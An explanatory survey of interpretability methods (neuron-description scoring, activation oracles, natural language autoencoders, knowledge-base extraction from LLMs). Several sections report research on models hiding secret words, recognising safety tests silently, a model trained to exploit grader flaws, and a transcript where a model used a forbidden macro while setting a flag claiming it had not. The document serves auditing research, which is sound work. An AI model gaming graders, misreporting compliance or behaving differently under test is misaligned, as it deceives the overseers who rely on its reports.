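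Huang and colleagues also explain how such descriptions can have high simulation scores. GPT-4's scores came from ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%. The description is wrong for half the inputs that fit it, yet its score will almost always be perfect.

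For the intervention test, the researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 XL solved without errors and that depended on a concept from the descriptions. For example, the model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to its activation for the year 2000. If this neuron carries the year to the output, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer in this way.

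They then swapped growing shares of the neurons in a layer, choosing them at random, by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones, while those chosen by activation had far more. In the first layer, the top 20% by activation accounted for 80% of the effect.

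The activation ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, but it still shows that some neurons mattered much more than others and that the descriptions mostly failed to identify them. The failure of single swaps is a different problem, because if a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one neuron would not let anyone control the concept.

### Sparse autoencoder features and easier tests

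SAE features are one response to this problem, but there can be millions of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source system to describe them and introduced five cheaper ways to score the descriptions. Their organisation, EleutherAI, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

In fuzzing, a scoring method that needs relatively little compute, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen found that simple rules could pass stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, without using the description. Most active examples were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had an accuracy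 of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the positions of the marks, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so didn't depend on their positions, had an accuracy of 0.969.

The simulation scores for GPT-2 XL have a similar weakness. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout those five texts and nowhere else scores 0.227, well above GPT-4's 0.160 on the same neurons. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it didn't use this method. But a simulator can get much of the score by recognising which texts activate the neuron, even if it can't tell which words in them do so.

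Chen also built a test for SAE features that removes the position shortcut. A commercial model scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions help to predict activations. Features ranked in broadly the same order on the original tests as on the new one. The shortcuts therefore cast more doubt on the size of published scores than on comparisons between features in the same test.

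Even a valid prediction may reveal little about what a model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a comparison in which features from trained and randomly initialised transformers had similar scores in several settings. For instance, a feature that tracks a particular word could exist in either kind of model, because different words produce different activations even before training.

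### Too broad, too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the formulas used to score explanations. Suppose a neuron activates on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every pet, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron. Only a score that penalizes both overly broad and overly narrow descriptions will always rank "pet" above the other two.

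The researchers took correct labels for neurons and made them too narrow by deleting half of the positive labels, or too broad by adding as many false ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tested passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when half of the inputs came from the top activations, as in the GPT-2 XL study. With real neurons, this correlation score fell in only about 60% of cases when the label was made too broad. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation of the misleading scores. Using only random texts avoids the bias but requires many more texts, because most neurons are rarely active.

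Choosing the examples with the strongest activations also affects what the explainer writes. In the toy addition network, one neuron computes the sum of the two ones digits minus 9, or zero if that is negative. Its three strongest activations are for 9 + 9, 9 + 8 and 8 + 9, so an explainer that saw only these might write "both ones digits are 8 or 9". This covers just 4 of the 45 pairs of digits that activate the neuron. If the simulator predicts 1 for pairs that fit the description and 0 for the rest, the description still has a simulation score of 0.55 over all 100 pairs. The correct condition, "the ones digits add up to 10 or more", scores 0.78 under the same rule, because it covers every active pair but leaves out how strongly each one activates the neuron.

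A common remedy is to show the explainer weaker activations as well. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer sees examples from several activation levels and from inactive texts. A language model then uses the description to predict the activation level of new examples, so the test covers more than recognising the strongest cases.

Better examples don't help if the feature is badly formed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two features that each respond to some mathematical terms. Each one looks sensible on its own, so scoring them separately doesn't reveal the problem. In their software, people compare such pairs and check descriptions from three language models against three different scores. Agreement between the models is useful evidence, but the models may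 share biases.

### What activates a feature and what it does

All these scores except the causal one test input-side descriptions, which cover what activates a component. An output-side description covers how the component affects the model's answer. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or help the model count sentences. "Active on full stops" would be equally accurate either way.

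Researchers can write an output-side description of a component by looking at which words it makes more likely, as Shone and Dunlap did for the neuron that adds "John" to the answer. They can then test the description by changing the component's activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for the task of indirect object identification and found features that responded strongly to a particular name as the right answer. Ablating one of these features weakened the model's preference for that name, but ablating 15 of them together still left the model right on 98% of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is a small sample from one model, and other parts of the network may have compensated for the ablations. Still, the results give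 good reason not to judge a feature's importance by how selectively it responds to a concept.

### Vague words and exact code

Some descriptions are hard to test because it is unclear exactly what they cover. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Readers can't ask for clarification, because the descriptions are generated automatically. To avoid this ambiguity, Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language rather than a restricted form of English, which would also take training to read.

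*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) compared descriptions in English and in code on more than 2,000 functions whose correct descriptions were already known. Some functions transform numbers or strings of letters. Others respond to a concept such as road transport, or give a country's capital unless the country is in a certain region. A language model repeatedly chooses inputs, receives the outputs and revises its hypothesis, then describes the function.

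The best of these agents, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general pattern but missed exceptions, such as a small range of numbers where the function behaved differently. On the string functions, its code passed an exact comparison with the true function only 23% of the time, while its English descriptions scored 82%.

The English test was much easier. Another language model read the description and picked the matching example of an input and output from three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The wrong options came from other functions, so a rough description was often enough, whereas code has to give the right output for each test input. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't mean that English captured the functions better.

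The choice of inputs mattered too. When the GPT-4 agent chose its own first inputs, it tended to begin with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to, say, spiders. On functions that respond to concepts, its score rose from 56% to 89% when the researchers supplied some relevant examples at the start. These results are for 2023 models, and stronger ones may well need less help.

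## Can a language model translate activations into English faithfully?

A verbalizer is a language model that researchers train to turn another model's activations into words. It describes the whole list of activations at a single point in a single text, whereas a description of a neuron summarises what the neuron does across many texts. Since a verbalizer's description doesn't depend on features or questions chosen in advance, it may bring up something nobody thought to look for. But a language model can write fluent English about an activation even when what it writes is false.

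A language model can take activations as input because it already turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. Researchers can put a placeholder token in the prompt, swap its numbers for the activations they want to understand, and let the model write.

### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes (2024) translates activations into English without any training. Researchers copy an activation into a new prompt for the same model and read what the model writes. LatentQA (2024) trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The activations come from conversations in which the model was instructed to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and those instructions supply the right answers for training.

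Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a language model that answers any question in plain English about another model's activations. The training data contained about one million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a model's instructions, taken from LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions based on seven classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive.
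- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply examples of this kind.

The oracle receives each activation v at a placeholder token, where its own activation is h. The new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h, so activations from different layers arrive at the same scale.

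Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. One model played a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow secretly encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. Oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use the model's internals on all four of the main tasks. On three, they also matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model.

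These tasks matter because a verbalizer might otherwise succeed by text inversion, which means working out the input text from the activations and answering from that text. Its answer would then contain no privileged information, meaning information about the model that isn't available from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a direct test in which one model rebuilds the text from the activations and an ordinary language model answers the question from the rebuilt text. If this does as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's success is no evidence that it conveys privileged information.

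The same problem affects models' reports about themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels about as well.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out text inversion by training models on facts about 100 invented people. The oracle received only the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and had to name, for example, the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the open models. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was in the model's weights and not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong.

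Results on less artificial tasks were worse. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and gave confident but made-up answers when pushed to be specific. Text inversion explained many apparent successes, which is unsurprising because most of the oracles' training was in predicting nearby tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a 2026 follow-up, changed the training data to discourage text inversion and modestly reduced vagueness and false claims.

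### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might train an oracle on that model, hoping the oracle will read it better. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can instead make the oracle worse at revealing what the model hides. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each version. In the clearest setting, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35% of the time.

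The oracle for "leaf" could still name "moon", even in a model that was hiding both words. A probe could also find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to turn it into an answer. It may have learned this because the hidden word left a trace in all the training activations and so never helped the oracle tell one right answer from another. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to bring the word back.

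The effect was much weaker for models that refused to talk about their word at all, because every oracle did badly on those. Still, the experiment suggests that auditors should train the oracle on a version of the model from before the model picked up the behaviour. They may not have such a version, since some behaviours emerge early in training.

A wrong answer would do less harm if the oracle gave a low confidence with it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with four oracles on the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each. They measured how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance:

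| Source of the confidence | Share of correct answers | Correct answer gets the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| The oracle's probabilities for a list of 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The number the oracle writes is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among repeated answers is a much better guide, and scoring a list of candidates is better still. Without the list, oracles often answered with a generic word such as "secret" or "password". Scoring the list found the right word in a third to a half of those samples, so the oracles had more information than their written answers showed. But Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list.

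### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Oracles also need somebody to think of the right question, and the question can suggest an answer. Training them mostly requires examples for which researchers already know what the activations contain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by asking one model for a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

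A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only this text. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a simple linear map that produces the rebuilt activation AR(z). Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

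Loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

In an NLA, English text takes the place of an SAE's list of feature strengths.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the loss with the error of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, the two carry neurons of the toy addition network have activations (6, 5) for 47 + 38 and (0, 0) for 42 + 31. The average is (3, 2.5), and each activation has a squared distance of 15.25 from it. Suppose the reconstructor returns (5, 4) for the first sum and (0, 0) for the second. The squared errors are 2 and 0, which average 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/15.25 ≈ 0.93.

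A verbalizer that started as a plain copy of the model wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features of the text that a language model would be using there to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage, the verbalizer is imitating Claude's guesses, which are mostly about the text.

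Reinforcement learning follows. For a given activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each receives the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. For 47 + 38, a description that leads to (6, 5) gets a reward of 0, and one that leads to (5, 4) gets −2. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with the true activations as targets. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

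The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs trained on three Claude models. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 high-end chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe. Describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

### Looking for hidden codes

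The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, all of which kept the meaning. The FVE fell only slightly after each change, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

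Two other changes lowered the FVE substantially: shortening the description to two or three sentences, and making it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers expected this, since both changes remove information. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so the second result suggests that false claims can help the reconstructor.

### Testing whether a model recognises a test

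Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent the suspicion without writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unwritten suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA's descriptions of the activations at those tokens. If any description referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

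Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is in a test. The researchers instead changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never wrote that it suspected a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the rate was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.
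- **Steering.** The researchers compared activations for a prompt stating that the model was in a test with those for a matched prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

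The percentages mean little on their own, because they depend on the number of tokens in each sample. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% would require only about 0.6% of descriptions to mention a test. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the NLA rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

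Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state inside the model differs between tests and real use. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that represented only that a prompt looks artificial, or has the format of a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way.

The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the prompts stay the same. But the added direction may only bring the topic of tests into the activations, in which case the verbalizer would mention tests regardless of what the model had concluded. There is good evidence that the NLA detects something test-related that the model doesn't write down. To show that this is a belief, researchers would also have to establish that it affects the model's behaviour as such a belief should.

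### Good reconstruction from false statements

A high FVE shows that a description contains enough information to rebuild an activation. It doesn't follow that the description is true, as four possible descriptions of the toy network's activations for 47 + 38 show. In each case, the reconstructor returns the average activation over all pairs of digits that fit the description, and it rebuilds (0, 0) for 42 + 31 perfectly:

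| Description | True? | Rebuilt activation | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ones digits add up to 15" | Yes | (6, 5) | 1.00 |
| "The ones digits are 9 and 6" | No | (6, 5) | 1.00 |
| "The ones digits add up to 14" | No | (5, 4) | 0.93 |
| "The ones digits add up to more than 9" | Yes | (3.67, 2.67) | 0.64 |

The activations depend only on the sum, so the verbalizer can't infer from them which two digits produced it. If it names a pair anyway, the pair may be wrong without reducing the reward. A specific description can even score much higher than a vague one that is true, despite being false itself.

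A description can also be wrong about what an activation does. Someone could falsely add to the first description that the network uses this sum to choose the last digit of the answer. These two neurons affect only the tens digit, but the activation rebuilt from the description could stay the same. Šekrst and Geld therefore distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining it. Reconstruction tests only identification, and explaining the activation's role requires an intervention.

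Real NLAs make many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had another model check the descriptions against them. The texts supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly gave the theme but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such confabulations stayed about the same while the FVE rose.

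The reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to truth. When the researchers deleted single claims, reconstruction worsened more for true claims than for false ones. However, deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this would be expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text, which true claims usually have. The differences were also too noisy for checking individual claims.

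Other experiments show that text can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B without any description of the model's internal state.

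A replication on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tested the problem most directly. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to replace its summaries with nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false, and used this for the warm start. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims of both NLAs on 1,000 new texts, calling a claim plausible if it was true of the text:

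| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in FVE but did very little to make the claims true, and it made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate.

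Training did remove falsehoods that didn't help the reconstructor. In another run, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. By contrast, the statements in the false warm start varied with the text, so they could help identify it.

The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true statements account for most of it. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else, and the final paragraph, which describes this last token, contributes far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained only on such final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements follow a pattern. If texts about exercise regularly lead to false claims about exercise books, the reconstructor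 can learn to infer the topic from the false claim. The two explanations are compatible, and the result for final paragraphs strongly supports the first.

The replication was limited to one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard set-up. Even its ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so a false warm start might have a different effect in a larger model. The false statements were also designed to be related to the text, so the experiment doesn't show that arbitrary falsehoods would work as well. It does show that a high FVE alone is no reason to believe a description. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than either version for Qwen, but its claims seem to have been much more accurate.

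### Themes, repetition and hypotheses

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than trusting every sentence, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and treat the result as a hypothesis to check by other means. The confabulation data support this approach, since themes were right more often than details, and recurring claims were more likely to be true.

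The approach has led to at least one discovery. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to that language long before the model used it, sometimes before the prompt contained any hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Because they could check the training data, their conclusion didn't depend on each description being accurate. Separate tests also supported other hypotheses, about a planned rhyme and an ignored tool result.

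In a more controlled test, a language model acting as auditor had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Developers had trained this version to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor found this motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. The motive didn't appear at all in the output of an NLA for a later layer, so a motive's absence from an NLA's output is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

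NLAs can also pick up information that isn't in the text. For each model trained to play Taboo, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The NLA could not have found the word by rebuilding the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain it.

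Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice to check hypotheses works best when it is least needed. Researchers can look for faulty training data, and they know a model's motive if they trained the model to have it. They have no such record for an ordinary model that might be hiding a goal. In one training transcript, for example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Descriptions from an NLA presented this as an attempt to mislead a grader. The transcript shows the macro and the variable, but the motive is much harder to confirm.

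This seriously limits the use of NLAs as evidence, but it matters less when researchers use them to find leads. If a description mentions a grader, researchers can test it, for instance by telling the model that nobody will grade its work. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, they have reason to doubt the description.

More training won't necessarily make the descriptions more useful as leads. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several measures of usefulness while training NLAs on Qwen3-8B. All the measures improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. This may be because information useful to an auditor takes up space that the verbalizer could use for details that improve reconstruction more.

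They also tried rewarding truth directly. A language model judge compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and gave higher rewards for accurate claims. Doing this throughout training made false claims rarer but the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA's description wrongly named two other universities, while the new one's mentioned only a "likely university setting". A phase of 50 steps at the end worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate with only a slight increase in vagueness. But the judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so they told it to neither reward nor penalise them.

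## How can a network be written down as a knowledge base?

Anyone who checks a free-text description first has to work out what each sentence claims. A knowledge base makes this easier, because every entry has the same form. The simplest useful example has two triples:

- (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris)
- (Paris, located in, France)

A query is a triple with a gap, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, ?), and the answer is whatever fills the gap. A rule of inference derives new triples from those already in the knowledge base. For example, if x is located in y, and y is located in z, then x is located in z. Applying this rule to (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) and (Paris, located in, France) gives (Eiffel Tower, located in, France).

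Someone who writes a network down as a knowledge base may be making either of two claims. The behavioural claim is that the network answers questions as if it held the facts in the knowledge base. The storage claim is that the network keeps those facts as separate entries and retrieves them when needed. Suppose a network answers that the Eiffel Tower is in France. It may have combined two stored facts, retrieved this fact directly, or only learned that "France" often appears near "Eiffel Tower". The answer is the same in all three cases, so it supports the behavioural claim but not the storage claim.

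### Extracting facts by asking

Petroni and colleagues tested the behavioural claim with a set of questions called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They turned known facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in …", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word in a fixed vocabulary. According to *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), the facts include 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and three relations about births and deaths.

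*CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT ranked the right word first for 32.5% of the Wikidata facts and 11.4% of the facts about births and deaths. These scores are lower bounds because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) points out.

LAMA can only find facts that somebody thought to ask about. In *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues instead started from one entity, such as Alan Turing, had the model name its relations and then the objects of those relations, and repeated this for the new entities. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method produced fewer than 100 triples per starting entity.

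The GPTKB project crawls on a much larger scale. It began with *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) and continued with Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*:

| Version | Model questioned | Triples | Entities | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
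| First GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $7,000 |

GPTKB 2.0, the newest version, is smaller partly because it handles names differently. Earlier versions treated each name as one entity, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* shared an entry, while two names for the same region had separate entries. GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity an ID number, a label, a short description and a list of other names.

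The crawl starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. GPT-5.1 lists facts about Bush as triples, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, identifies which objects are entities and checks whether each is already in the knowledge base. New entities get a description and become the subjects of later questions. When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, the knowledge base listed 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the true number was 21.

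The resulting knowledge base can answer questions about the model's knowledge as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or more women, and it answered men. In GPTKB v1.5, "female" appears 1.16 times as often as "male". However, only about 22% of the people in it have a stated gender, so the ratio may not hold for everyone GPT-4.1 could describe.

### Accurate, complete or repeatable

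Human judges checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 against the web and found 94.5% to be true. A language model judged 92.8% of a larger sample to be true. For v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues reported only about 75%. Part of this difference comes from the test. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a paper on the project's website, reports that the share the language model judged true fell from 92.8% to 80% when the model did not see the description of each triple's subject. Version 1.5 had no such descriptions.

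The percentages above mostly measure how accurate GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 are, whereas a faithful knowledge base would record a model's mistakes too. To find out whether a knowledge base is faithful, researchers have to question the model again and see whether it gives the same facts.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) repeated small crawls on single topics. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of shared entities divided by the number that appear in either run. This measure is strict. If one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the overlap is only 1/4 because the two names for the temple count as different entities. Ten runs with GPT-4.1-mini had an average overlap of 0.33 for ancient Babylon and 0.51 for the German stock index DAX 40. When near-identical meanings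 counted as matches, 58% to 69% of entities had a match in another run. Well-known entities recurred more often than obscure ones.

Some crawls never finished, so the size of the knowledge base depended on when the researchers stopped them. GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new entities about Babylon after producing roughly 1,700 in three hours. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 after four days without finishing, and many were invented or, like Iraq's central bank, off topic.

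Rules of inference cause a different problem. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16% of the spouse triples in v1.5 have a matching triple in the other direction. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing triples, it gave the right name in 9% of cases, gave no name in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. A rule that marriage is symmetric would therefore make the knowledge base a more complete description of the world but a less faithful description of GPT-4.1.

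In autumn 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, compared 20 models, though not the newest ones, by asking each for everything it knew about 500 random Wikipedia topics. They measured precision, the share of a model's triples that a collection of web pages supported, and recall, the share of facts from those pages that the model stated:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
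| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

No model had a higher recall than Gemini 3 Flash. The precision figures are probably too low, because a true statement counts against a model if the collected pages don't contain it.

Low recall doesn't show that a model lacks the missing facts. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 topics at low reasoning effort, but for only 15 at high effort. In another test, GPT-5.4 gave an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training was the cause. Models also made claims about things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. Out of 100 invented subjects, GPT-5.4 described 22 and Llama 4 Scout described 91. An extracted knowledge base can therefore omit much of what a model could say and include statements that the model made up when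 asked.

### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

The storage claim needs evidence from inside the network. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's MLPs, also called feed-forward layers, work as key-value memories. A key-value memory is a table in which each key retrieves an associated value. If x is the list of numbers at one token position, the layer computes

MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

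with one term for each neuron. The key kᵢ consists of the weights coming into neuron i, and the value vᵢ of the weights going out. The function f can be ReLU. The better x matches a key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the residual stream.

A single neuron could hold a triple in this way. Suppose x contains three numbers. The first is 1 if the text is about the Eiffel Tower, the second is 1 if it is about a location, and the third is 1 if it is about a height. Each is 0 otherwise. A neuron has the key (1, 1, 0) and a constant of −1. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in", x is (1, 1, 0), so the neuron's activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For a question about the tower's height, x is (1, 0, 1) and the activation is 0. For a question about where another building is, x is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is also 0. If the neuron's value raises the score of "Paris", the neuron acts as an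 entry for (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris).

Geva and colleagues found that keys in a trained network responded to patterns in text that people could recognise. In lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as phrases with the same last word, and in higher layers they were more often topics. The values in higher layers tended to give more weight to words likely to follow the pattern. This supports the comparison with a table, but a phrase ending or a topic is not a triple, so the table's rows need not be facts.

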